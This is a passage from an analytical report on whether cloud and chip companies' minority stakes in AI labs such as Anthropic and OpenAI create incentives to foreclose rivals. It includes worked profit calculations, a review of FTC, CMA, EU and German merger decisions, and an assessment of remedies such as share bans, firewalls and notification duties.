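The stake makes refusal more attractive, but 79% is a large share of the sales for the partner to win when customers can choose among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. If the partner won 30%, the cloud company would get back about $1.5 billion of the $4 billion it gave up. These calculations leave out the partner's other costs, which would raise the thresholds.

Two of the assumptions make refusal look more profitable: that the partner buys all its extra computing from its investor, and that the refused lab can't get the computing anywhere else. Anthropic buys from at least four companies, and if it bought only half of the extra computing from Amazon, refusal would not be profitable even if Anthropic won every sale. If the refused lab replaced 80% of the computing, the cloud company could gain at most $1 billion and would still lose $4 billion. Having other suppliers therefore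 limits the damage to a refused lab and also makes refusal unprofitable for the cloud company.

A cloud company with real power over a lab would normally do better by raising its prices than by refusing to serve the lab. If the lab can't switch providers, a 20% price increase on a $10 billion order brings in another $2 billion. The higher price also weakens the lab, which is why economists count raising a rival's costs as a form of foreclosure.

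Chip companies have the most power to withhold supplies from rival labs, but their stakes give them the least to gain from it. Nvidia owns 0.9% of Anthropic, so if it gave up $4 billion of profit by refusing to supply rivals, Anthropic would have to earn more than $400 billion extra for Nvidia's stake to make up the loss. TSMC owns about 0.05%, so Anthropic would have to earn over $8 trillion extra to make up the same loss.

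### Shortages and the cloud company's own model

The $4 billion loss is based on the assumption that the cloud company can avoid the cost of the capacity by not building it. The next table changes that assumption, keeps the 14.6% stake, and leaves out the partner's spending with the cloud company.

| What happens after the refusal | Cost to the cloud company | Extra profit the partner must make |
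|---|---|---|
| It never builds the capacity | $4bn | $27bn |
| The capacity exists and stands empty, saving $1bn of power | $9bn | $62bn |
| It never builds, and its own model earns $2bn more | $2bn | $14bn |
| It resells 90% of existing capacity at the same price | $0.9bn | $6bn |
| It resells all of it at the same price | Nothing | Any gain at all |

A cloud company could shut out a rival lab more easily during a shortage. If other customers are waiting, it can turn the lab away and rent the same machines to the next customer without losing revenue. It could also rent them to its partner. The refused lab will struggle to find a replacement because other suppliers are short too. It would also be very hard to prove that the company meant to harm the lab, since it has to turn somebody away.

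A cloud company benefits much more from its own model's gains than from its partner's. Google keeps all of each extra dollar that Gemini earns, but only 13.4 cents of each extra dollar that Anthropic earns. Anthropic may therefore be the lab with the most to fear from Google.

Suppose Google refused a $10 billion computing order from Anthropic, and Anthropic could not replace the computing and lost $17.2 billion of sales. If Gemini won all of those sales, it would make about $11.2 billion, because Google would provide its computing at cost. Google would lose its $4 billion margin on the order and about $1 billion through its Anthropic shares, so it would gain overall if Gemini won more than 44% of the sales. Without the shares, the threshold would be 36%. The investment gives Google a reason to treat Anthropic better than it would treat an independent lab, but the protection is modest.

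### Stakes with and without control

Foreclosure theory mostly concerns companies that own both the supplier and the competitor outright. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) reviews work from 1990 showing that such a company can profit by cutting off rivals even when they could manage without its product. A minority stake is different because the owner's share of the profits may not match its control over decisions. Salop and O'Brien's separate weights for profit share and control are useful here too.

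A cloud company with a silent stake in a lab still controls its own data centres and can refuse to supply rival labs. It would bear the whole cost of refusing but receive only part of the benefit, so it has less reason to refuse than if it had fully merged with the lab.

The danger is much greater if a lab's owners control the cloud company instead. If they owned only 20% of its shares and made it turn away a rival's $10 billion order, they would bear only $0.8 billion of its $4 billion loss, and their lab would keep all of the gain. The other shareholders would bear the rest of the loss. A partial stake with control can therefore lead to more foreclosure than a full merger, although those shareholders could sue.

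None of the stakes in this industry is like that. OpenAI may come to own about a tenth of AMD through its warrant, and Anthropic about 5% of Akamai, but neither stake would give the lab control of its supplier. SpaceXAI both trains Grok and rents computing to Anthropic, so if it refused to serve Anthropic, it would bear the full cost and keep the full gain. That makes it closer to the last row of the ownership table than Amazon is.

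A merger between a supplier and its customer can also help buyers. When a cloud company and a lab each add a profit margin, the final price is higher than a single company would choose. Xu and colleagues model a similar merger, between a lab and a company that builds products on the lab's AI model. The merged company no longer pays a fee for that model, but it gives up the option of switching to a better one from another lab. Customers gain when experience with one model makes that model much cheaper to adapt, and can lose otherwise. A minority stake brings little of the benefit, since the cloud company and the lab still charge each other, but it leaves the lab free to choose other suppliers.

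### Worse service instead of a refusal

A supplier can put a rival at a disadvantage without cutting it off, by giving it slower responses, less capacity at busy times or later access to new features. All of these are harder to detect than a refusal to supply. Besanson models this for a company that sells access to an AI model and also sells its own product built on that model. Anthropic does both, and its coding tool, Claude Code, competes with other companies' coding tools that run on Claude.

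In the model, the quality of each product depends partly on the service the AI company provides and partly on the developer's own work. The AI company gains by giving its rivals worse service than it gives itself when:

α × m × S × (1 − S + s) > p × ρ × η ÷ q

The left side measures the profit from customers who switch. In it, α is how much the service matters to the quality of the final product, m is the profit margin on the AI company's own product, S is that product's market share and s is each rival's share. The right side measures the fees that the AI company loses when rivals leave. On this side, p is the fee a rival pays for access, ρ is the chance that the rival stays in the market, η is how strongly that chance responds to service quality, and q is the quality of service the rival gets.

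Bad service is therefore most likely where the AI company profits a lot from its own product and little from selling access, and less likely where rivals can easily switch suppliers. In the model, worse service also does extra damage because developers put less work into a product that customers are already abandoning.

Besanson does not include minority stakes, but a cloud company that owned 14.6% of the favoured product would count only 14.6% of the left-hand side. If the left side were $300 million and the right $200 million under full ownership, the left would fall to about $44 million and bad service would no longer be profitable.

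Using adoption data from April 2026, Besanson judges that conditions favour this behaviour most at Google and OpenAI, and that Anthropic's risk is low for consumer products and higher for coding tools. The comparisons are rough and rest on assumed values. Besanson's model also has only one supplier, whereas most developers can choose among several. Software that sends each request to the most suitable AI model makes switching even easier.

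A lab can also keep its best model for selected customers. In Besanson's example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone in April 2026 but limited Claude Mythos Preview to chosen partners. Anthropic's reason was safety, but a company left off such a list is at a disadvantage whatever the reason. An investor that secured early access for itself could gain an advantage without refusing its rivals anything.

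### Removing a rival from the marketplace

A cloud company loses less by refusing to sell a rival lab's model than by refusing to supply the lab with computing, because many of the model's customers will choose another model in the same marketplace. Suppose a rival lab sells $1 billion through the marketplace, and the cloud company makes 36% of that from its fee and the computing. If it removes the model and 20% of the customers leave, it loses $72 million.

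Suppose also that half of the original sales move to the partner lab, which earns $44 on each $100 of sales after fees and computing costs. The partner then earns another $220 million, and a 14.6% owner's share of that is $32 million. The cloud company still loses overall, but it would break even if only 9% of the customers left.

If a cloud company removes a leading lab's model, customers who leave may also move their databases and other software to another cloud, which would cost the company far more than the lost fees. Customers are much more likely to do that over Claude or GPT than over a model few of them use, so the company risks much less by ignoring a new lab's model. A missing or badly placed listing could seriously hurt a small lab that has no sales staff of its own.

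### What the cloud companies have done

The big cloud companies now sell to and invest in their partners' rivals. Microsoft sells Claude as well as OpenAI's models, and Amazon owns part of OpenAI as well as Anthropic. Google rents computing power to Meta, and in Cen and colleagues' data, OpenAI offers its models on Google's cloud. More than half of the ties in their map link companies in different clusters, which would be surprising if each investor were shutting out its partner's rivals.

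Owning shares in both labs also makes refusal less profitable. If Amazon turned down a $10 billion order from OpenAI, and OpenAI's profits fell by as much as Anthropic's rose, Amazon would gain 14.6% of the increase and lose about 5% of the fall. Anthropic's profits would have to rise by almost $42 billion to make up for the lost order, compared with $27 billion if Amazon owned no OpenAI shares.

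The clearest documented case of rationing is Google's limit on Meta's use of Gemini, which Meta had been using to find scams and harmful content. Google could not supply as much computing capacity as Meta wanted, according to a Financial Times report described in *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026). Meta told its staff to use AI more efficiently, and some of its projects were late, according to *Google Limits Meta’s Gemini Access as AI Demand Surges* (Curry, 2026).

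A shortage of computing explains Google's limits on Meta better than foreclosure does, even though the two companies compete in AI models. Google limited several other customers too, although Meta was hit particularly hard, and Google was so short of computing that it bought some from SpaceX. Meta also responded by moving work to its own model, Muse Spark, which a company trying to weaken Meta would be unlikely to want. Still, Google had to decide which customers to limit, and nobody outside the company knows how it chose.

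Google was also rationing computing power among its own researchers. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal article (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026), describes how Google cut the computing for a team under Noam Shazeer in favour of another project. Shazeer, whom Google had hired back from Character.AI in 2024, soon left for OpenAI. When a company's own projects compete this hard for capacity, an outside lab can lose out even if nobody wants to harm it.

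Nvidia may have tried to influence who can rent computing from other companies' clouds. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* describes an August 2026 report that Nvidia had told cloud providers to lease its GPUs only to customers it approved. Nvidia denied that it had paused the programme. If the report is accurate, Nvidia could keep a lab from renting most of the world's accelerators without dealing with the lab directly. Nvidia owns shares in so many labs that it has little reason to use this power to favour one of them, though it might prefer customers who aren't designing their own chips.

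OpenAI and Anthropic have also reserved so much capacity years in advance that a newer lab may find the best of it taken, even though no one refused to supply it. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller lab because it has spread its computing across several suppliers. But the analyst also distinguishes contracted capacity from capacity that is already powered and running. Clark and colleagues report that venture capital firms now use access to chips to attract start-ups, so some young labs get computing through investors who don't run a cloud.

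By late November 2026 the shortage seemed to be easing, which makes it more expensive to turn a rival lab away. According to brokers cited in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, some start-ups were quietly trying to rent out computing they had reserved. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that Anthropic was handing back chips to SpaceXAI, which had cut its rents. On paper SpaceXAI has one of the strongest reasons to shut out a rival, since it owns Grok outright, and it can soon end Anthropic's contracts on 90 days' notice. But Anthropic had agreed to pay it about $37 billion a year at the full rate. At a 40% margin on that rent, Grok would have to earn roughly another $15 billion a year to make up for losing Anthropic, unless SpaceXAI could find other tenants at the same price.

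## What competition authorities have decided

Competition authorities in the United States, Britain, Germany and the European Union have examined the partnerships between cloud companies and AI labs. None of their reviews led to an order to sell shares or change a contract, and most ended before the authority assessed the effect on competition. In Europe, an authority can review a deal as a merger only if the buyer gains enough influence over the other company, and usually only if that company does enough local business. The investors mostly hold non-voting shares, and the labs were small when the reviews took place.

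### When a minority stake counts as a merger

American law has the widest reach. Section 7 of the Clayton Act, passed in 1914, covers the purchase of "any part" of a company's stock if the purchase may substantially lessen competition. It sets no minimum percentage, and the buyer doesn't have to gain control. It exempts buyers who hold shares "solely for investment" and don't use them, "by voting or otherwise", to reduce competition.

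The closest precedent is the US government's case against the chemical company du Pont, which bought 23% of General Motors between 1917 and 1919 and came to supply about two thirds of its car paint. The government sued in 1949, and in 1957 the Supreme Court ruled that the stake broke section 7 of the Clayton Act because it had probably helped du Pont win the orders. A lower court then let du Pont keep the shares if it gave up most of the votes. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that this was not enough and du Pont had to sell the shares.

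Like du Pont, which supplied General Motors while owning part of it, Amazon supplies a company it partly owns, and du Pont's experience suggests that giving up votes does not protect a stake from antitrust law. But du Pont's shares had carried votes for decades, and its rivals lost General Motors' business because of them. Anthropic buys computing from Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI as well as Amazon, so a court would find it harder to conclude that Amazon's shares had closed off the market. The investment exception might not help Amazon much, though, since an investor that supplies the lab and competes with it would struggle to show that it invested only for a financial return.

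The 2023 US merger guidelines list three ways a partial stake can harm competition. The investor may influence the company it bought into. Even without influence, it may compete less hard because it shares in its rival's profits, or it may learn the rival's secrets.

Section 8 of the same Act bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies above a certain size. Reid Hoffman was still on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI when the two were starting to sell competing products. Section 8 does not mention non-voting observers, such as the one Microsoft later had at OpenAI. Observers hear much the same information as directors, so this is a gap if the aim is to keep rivals from learning each other's plans.

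The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 also requires companies to notify the American authorities before large purchases. But they don't have to report purchases of non-voting shares, and an investor can buy up to 10% of a company's voting shares without notice if it does so only as an investment. Amazon and Google could therefore build up large non-voting stakes in Anthropic without filing. The authorities keep the filings they receive confidential, so outsiders usually can't tell which stakes in OpenAI were reported.

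European authorities have to establish some degree of control first.

| Authority | Lowest level of influence it can review | What can provide it |
|---|---|---|
| United States, section 7 | None required | Any shares, if the purchase may harm competition |
| United Kingdom | Material influence | Votes, a board seat, or dependence on the investor |
| Germany | Competitively significant influence | Usually a stake combined with other rights; 25% of the shares or votes is enough alone |
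| European Union | Decisive influence | Most of the votes, or a veto over the budget or senior managers |

In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) recognises three levels of control. Material influence is the ability to affect a company's policy, de facto control is the ability to determine it in practice, and legal control normally means a majority of the votes. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, a move from one level to the next counts as a new merger. An authority that missed the first investment may therefore be able to review a later increase in control.

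The CMA normally presumes material influence above 25% of the votes and may look at holdings of 15% or more. It can also find influence without any votes. Under the guidance it applied in *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), a supplier might have material influence over a company that depended on its loans if the supplier could threaten to withdraw them. A company might also avoid a strategy because it expected conflict with an investor, and this influence would leave no record of anyone using a contractual right.

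### The FTC's study

The FTC studied the partnerships under section 6(b) of the FTC Act rather than section 7 of the Clayton Act. Section 6(b) lets it order companies to answer questions even when it has no particular law enforcement purpose. Lina Khan, then its chair, said in early 2024 that she wanted to know whether the investors required cloud spending, board seats or exclusivity in return for their money, according to Axios' *FTC chair Khan* (2024).

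In January 2024, the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide their partnership agreements and the reasons for them, information on the agreements' practical effects on product launches and oversight, their own analysis of competition, and anything they had given to other governments. The companies supplied documents until September 2024. FTC staff published their report in January 2025, adding public information up to that month.

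FTC staff identified three areas to watch: rivals' access to computing and talent, the cost to labs of switching cloud providers, and the sensitive information that cloud companies receive. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve "a growing number of startups" that needed accelerators for short periods but couldn't sign long contracts. Another document included a complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were hoarding scarce accelerators. Staff also asked whether the partnerships might concentrate the small pool of experienced researchers in a few companies. One company in the study believed that only a few developers would be able to go far beyond the best models of the time, according to an FTC blog post about the study.

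These documents show a shortage that hurt small customers. They don't show that any cloud company turned a start-up away to protect its partner. To assess the effect on competition, staff would have needed evidence from companies outside the study, such as the start-ups and competing clouds. Staff said such an assessment was beyond the report's scope and made no finding on whether anyone had broken the law. They published their findings in anonymous or combined form to protect trade secrets, which makes it hard to tell which partnership a finding concerns.

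The FTC announced that all five commissioners had voted to release the report. Two objected to its section on future effects. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support predictions about the industry, and told readers to skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism". But he also wrote that AI might be the most serious challenge yet to the large technology companies, and that the FTC should make sure they did not weaken that challenge by controlling AI developers.

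He and Melissa Holyoak joined each other's statements. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) valued the report's detail but wanted future work to cover free speech. She suggested that the FTC might ask whether contracts between cloud companies and labs restrict what the public can say or see.

Ferguson is right that the study proves little about competition, and staff said much the same. The three areas are still useful without the predictions, because the study is the only one that drew on the companies' internal documents across all three partnerships. Some of what it described, especially the spending commitments, has also since become a much bigger issue. Ferguson became the FTC's chair within days of writing his statement, so how far the agency follows up has depended largely on him.

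### Britain's five reviews

The CMA looked at five deals between 2023 and 2025 and decided that four of them did not qualify as mergers it could review.

| Deal | Decision | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | Did not qualify | No material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | Sept 2024 | Qualified, then cleared | Inflection had little business in Britain |
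| Amazon and Anthropic | Sept 2024 | Did not qualify | Anthropic's British business was too small |
| Google and Anthropic | Nov 2024 | Did not qualify | No material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Did not qualify | Influence had not grown into control |

Microsoft's stake in Mistral was tiny, so the main question was whether its contracts with Mistral gave it influence. *The rise of 'intelligent' partnerships*, an analysis by the law firm Linklaters, reports that the CMA found these agreements were not significant enough to make Mistral dependent on Microsoft. Weil, another law firm, considers the decision important mainly because the CMA used it to set out how supply contracts could create material influence in AI partnerships. The CMA might decide differently about a lab that bought nearly all its computing from one investor.

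Of the five deals, the CMA treated only Microsoft's 2024 deal with Inflection as a merger, even though Microsoft bought no shares in the company. Microsoft had hired Inflection's core team, with its know-how, and gained access to its intellectual property. The CMA decided that this amounted to acquiring a business, but cleared the deal because few people in Britain used Inflection's products.

This is a sensible result, since the lab stopped competing for chatbot users when its team left. It also shows that the number of shares matters little, because merger control may apply to hiring a lab's staff but not to investing $18 billion in one.

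The CMA found that it could not review Amazon's deal with Anthropic, so it did not have to decide whether Amazon had material influence. At the time, it could review a deal only if the target's British revenue exceeded £70 million or the two companies together supplied at least a quarter of some product in Britain, and it found that neither condition held. Data Phoenix, a technology news site, noted that the CMA did rule on influence in its Google decision two months later.

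Google's deal also failed the revenue test, but the CMA examined Google's influence over Anthropic in detail. Google had no votes, no right to a board seat and no exclusive contract to supply computing or sell Claude. As far as Anthropic knew, no trustee of its Long-Term Benefit Trust had worked for Google. Google had the right to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. The CMA accepted that such rights could, in principle, contribute to influence over a company, but other Anthropic investors had the same or similar rights. The CMA also read many internal documents and found no sign of influence by other routes.

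According to the decision, Google obtained the earliest version of these rights in October 2022, in a side letter to its investment. The CMA learned of them only in April 2024, while it was examining Amazon's deal.

Some of the CMA's reasons would no longer apply today. The revenue threshold has been £100 million (about $130 million) since January 2025. Anthropic almost certainly earns more than that in Britain, since the threshold is 0.2% of its total sales at their third-quarter rate. A new rule also lets the CMA review some deals in which only the buyer is large, if the target has a link to Britain. Anthropic's contracts with Google are also far larger now, although its cash and other suppliers make it less dependent on any one supplier. If Amazon or Google made a new investment today, the argument would be about influence, not the size of Anthropic's British sales.

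### How Microsoft's influence over OpenAI escaped review

The CMA opened its longest review on 8 December 2023, three weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. It thought Microsoft might have gained control of OpenAI, given its role in bringing him back. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. The CMA therefore had to decide whether that influence had increased to de facto control.

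The CMA considered three possible sources of control: Microsoft's investment and role in OpenAI's governance, its supply of computing power, and its rights to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft had few formal powers. Its 2019 and 2021 agreements allowed it to appoint one director to the nonprofit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreement dropped this right. OpenAI decided which models to develop and what research to pursue.

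The stronger argument that Microsoft controlled OpenAI was that OpenAI had relied on it entirely for computing. In January 2025, during the review, Microsoft gave up its exclusivity over new capacity. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" but did not control OpenAI's commercial policy, citing in particular OpenAI's falling reliance on Microsoft's computing. The decision would have been closer under the old contract.

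The CMA believed that Microsoft had a high level of influence over OpenAI but could not review the effects. It had passed over the 2019 investment because OpenAI was not yet selling anything in Britain. When Microsoft sent a briefing note about the new agreement in February 2023, the CMA declined to investigate because Microsoft's influence had probably not changed. By the time OpenAI became important, the deadline for reviewing the 2019 deal had passed, since the CMA normally has four months after a deal is completed and becomes public.

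Critics suggested that politics had influenced the outcome, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. The government was pressing regulators to support economic growth, and in January 2025 it had replaced the CMA's chair with a former head of Amazon's British business. The critics also noted that the decision came a day after the inquiry formally began, but that timing means very little because the CMA had been collecting evidence for 15 months. The reasoning fits the earlier decisions, and the contract did change in January 2025. There is no direct evidence of interference, though an authority under pressure to be friendlier to business might well have decided a close case this way.

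Besides Altman's return, the CMA had worried that Microsoft could stop other cloud companies and makers of office software from getting OpenAI's best models, or that rival suppliers of AI computing would lose a large customer. These two competition worries have since become less serious, because OpenAI now buys from many suppliers and Microsoft has given up its exclusive access to OpenAI's models. The CMA stated that its decision was not a finding that the partnership raised no competition concerns, so headlines that described the deal as "cleared" were misleading.

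### The European Commission and Germany

The European Commission began examining Microsoft's investment in OpenAI in January 2024. In June its competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, announced that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI, so EU merger rules did not apply. The Commission could still use its rules against anti-competitive agreements, and it asked Microsoft for information about the exclusive parts of the contract. Those rules cover companies that don't control each other, so they fit most of the labs' contracts better than merger rules do.

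The European Commission considered Microsoft's deal with Inflection a merger, since Microsoft had taken over what Inflection needed to compete, but Inflection's European revenue was too low to meet the normal thresholds for review. Seven member states asked the Commission to review it anyway. In September 2024 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about a cancer-testing company, that the Commission could not accept such requests from countries that had no power to review a deal themselves. The seven states withdrew their requests, and the Commission dropped the case.

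Germany's Bundeskartellamt was the first authority to reach a view on OpenAI, in November 2023. It found that Microsoft had gained a competitively significant influence over OpenAI in 2019, but that OpenAI did not have substantial operations in Germany at the time. It said it would look again if Microsoft's influence grew. A year later it decided that the Inflection deal was also a merger, but that Inflection had done too little business in Germany for it to review the deal. The British authority also found that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI, but both authorities were too late to act on how Microsoft first gained it.

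### Google's AI stakes in the American search case

American courts have come closest to dealing with a stake in an AI lab, in a case about search engines. In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In November the Department of Justice asked the court to bar Google from owning shares in companies whose AI products compete with search, which would have forced it to sell its stake in Anthropic.

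The Department reasoned that people increasingly ask chatbots what they used to ask a search engine. A company with a monopoly in search has a reason to buy into the product that might replace it. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would lower its value, make it harder to raise money, and help larger rivals. In March 2025 the Department dropped the demand, citing the risk of unintended consequences for AI, and asked instead that Google give notice of future investments in AI companies.

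In September 2025, Mehta's remedies restricted Google's exclusive distribution contracts and required it to share some search data, but left its stake in Anthropic alone. The Justice Department had dropped its original request that Google sell the stake, which was then about 14%, and was already worried that a sale would do more harm than good. The request might have failed anyway, because the trial was about deals that made Google the default search engine on phones and browsers, not about AI investments, and courts usually want a remedy to fit the violation.

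### What changed in 2026

On 26 October 2026, the day Anthropic published its first IPO filing, the FTC demanded that company executives testify in an investigation of AI safety (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). This was the agency's most prominent action against Anthropic that year, and it did not concern the company's shareholders.

Ferguson has also questioned the motives of AI companies that asked Washington for more safety rules, and for antitrust exemptions so that they could agree among themselves to limit AI development. He doubted that they were sincere, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Such an agreement could make development safer, but the companies could also use it to protect their profits. Overlapping shareholders would increase that risk, because Amazon would gain from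 less competition between Anthropic and OpenAI.

Khan returned to the debate over Anthropic's IPO with the warning about conflicts of interest that Lichtenberg reported. A few weeks earlier, in October 2026, she had called on Congress to help regulate AI and said self-regulation by large technology companies was "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). She was responding to principles that AI leaders had signed, not to the investments.

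Anthropic's IPO prospectus disclosed more than any of the merger reviews. It gives the size of Amazon's and Google's holdings, the terms of their notes and the minimum sums in their cloud contracts. The CMA redacted comparable figures from its public decision, including Google's percentage stake. If OpenAI lists in 2027, investors and competition lawyers will probably learn more about its partnership with Microsoft than they did from the CMA's 15-month review.

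### A ban on owning shares in rival labs

The most direct remedy would be to ban companies that train their own models from owning shares in competing labs. Regulators would not have to prove influence or decide how large a stake matters. The ban would remove a cloud company's incentive to compete less hard with a lab it partly owns, and it would stop Amazon from holding shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

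However, a ban would also cut off funding. Amazon and Nvidia, which both have their own models, provided most of the money that OpenAI raised in 2026. Anthropic needs such investors less now that it has raised money from the public. A ban in 2023 would have damaged both labs far more and might have left the largest technology companies with fewer competitors.

A ban would be difficult to apply to existing stakes. Amazon and Google together hold 3.7 billion Anthropic shares, more than three times as many as the company sold in its IPO, so they would need years to sell without depressing the price. A compromise would be to allow current stakes but forbid new ones.

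Banning cloud companies from holding stakes in AI labs might not protect the labs from their suppliers. Microsoft's influence over OpenAI during the crisis over Sam Altman's firing did not depend on its shares, and a cloud company that sold its stake would have less reason to treat the lab well.

### Firewalls

A firewall keeps confidential information from people who could misuse it. Under this remedy, Amazon staff who see Claude's sales figures or Anthropic's chip plans could not work on Nova or share that information with those who do. Authorities often accept similar promises when a company buys a supplier that also serves its competitors. Firewalls cost little, leave the investment in place, and directly address the FTC staff's concern about sensitive information.

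Firewalls are hard to enforce. After the study, FTC staff listed how cloud companies share information between their AI, investment and cloud teams as an unanswered question. An outside monitor could check who opened which files, but not what a manager remembered from a meeting. Senior executives are responsible for all three businesses, and someone has to decide how to divide scarce accelerators among them. A firewall also doesn't change incentives, since a cloud company's chief executive knows how many Anthropic shares the company owns whether or not staff can talk to one another.

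### Separating clouds from models

A more drastic proposal is to make companies choose between running a large cloud and training models that compete with their customers'. A law professor at one of the FTC's events worried that innovation would decline if the large clouds could copy new ideas into their own products. Separation would remove the temptation to do this, or to give the company's own model the best chips during a shortage.

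A rule separating cloud companies from AI models would have a precedent in American railway law. In 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying most goods that they had produced themselves, because railways that owned coal mines were squeezing out independent mines. The Supreme Court weakened the rule three years later by deciding that a railway could still carry coal from a company in which it held shares. A similar rule for cloud companies would need to cover minority stakes explicitly, or one could put its models in a separate firm and keep a large stake in it.

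The drawbacks would be large. Google designs its TPUs and Gemini together, and would lose some of the efficiency this brings. A stand-alone Gemini would have to pay a cloud company's profit margin for computing, and might be a weaker competitor to OpenAI and Anthropic than it is now. Amazon and Microsoft might close their model businesses rather than sell them, leaving fewer labs.

A milder rule would let cloud companies keep their models but require them to offer rival labs the same terms and service they give their own labs. This would preserve the efficiencies. But a regulator would have to compare the price Google charges Anthropic with the internal price Google sets for itself, and decide whether a delay came from a shortage or from favouritism.

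### A duty to report stakes

Lawmakers could also require large technology companies to notify authorities of significant investments in AI labs, even in non-voting shares. The best argument for this is the CMA's late discovery of Google's side letter. In an earlier FTC study, staff found that five large technology companies made 616 acquisitions between 2010 and 2019 that they did not have to report, including 94 above the normal size threshold. In June 2024 France's competition authority suggested that the European Commission collect information on minority stakes when the largest platforms report their acquisitions.

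Investors might be slower to commit to small labs if every funding round needed a filing, though a high threshold would exempt most of these labs. A more serious objection is that being notified of a deal does not give an authority the power to act on it. The CMA knew about Microsoft's 2023 agreement with OpenAI before most of the public did, and decided not to investigate. European authorities would also need a lower control test, or more time to return to a deal whose effects become clear later. American authorities can already challenge a deal long after it is made, as the government did when it sued du Pont about thirty years after the company bought its shares.

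Some proposals would leave the stakes in place but make labs less dependent on their investors. Marciniak argues that competition enforcement is necessary but insufficient, and calls for services that work together and publicly funded computing for researchers. The EU has already moved in this direction. From January 2027, its Data Act will ban cloud companies from charging customers to switch providers. This could help a smaller lab whose data is stuck in one cloud, but it would do little for Anthropic, whose largest switching cost is the minimum it has agreed to pay.
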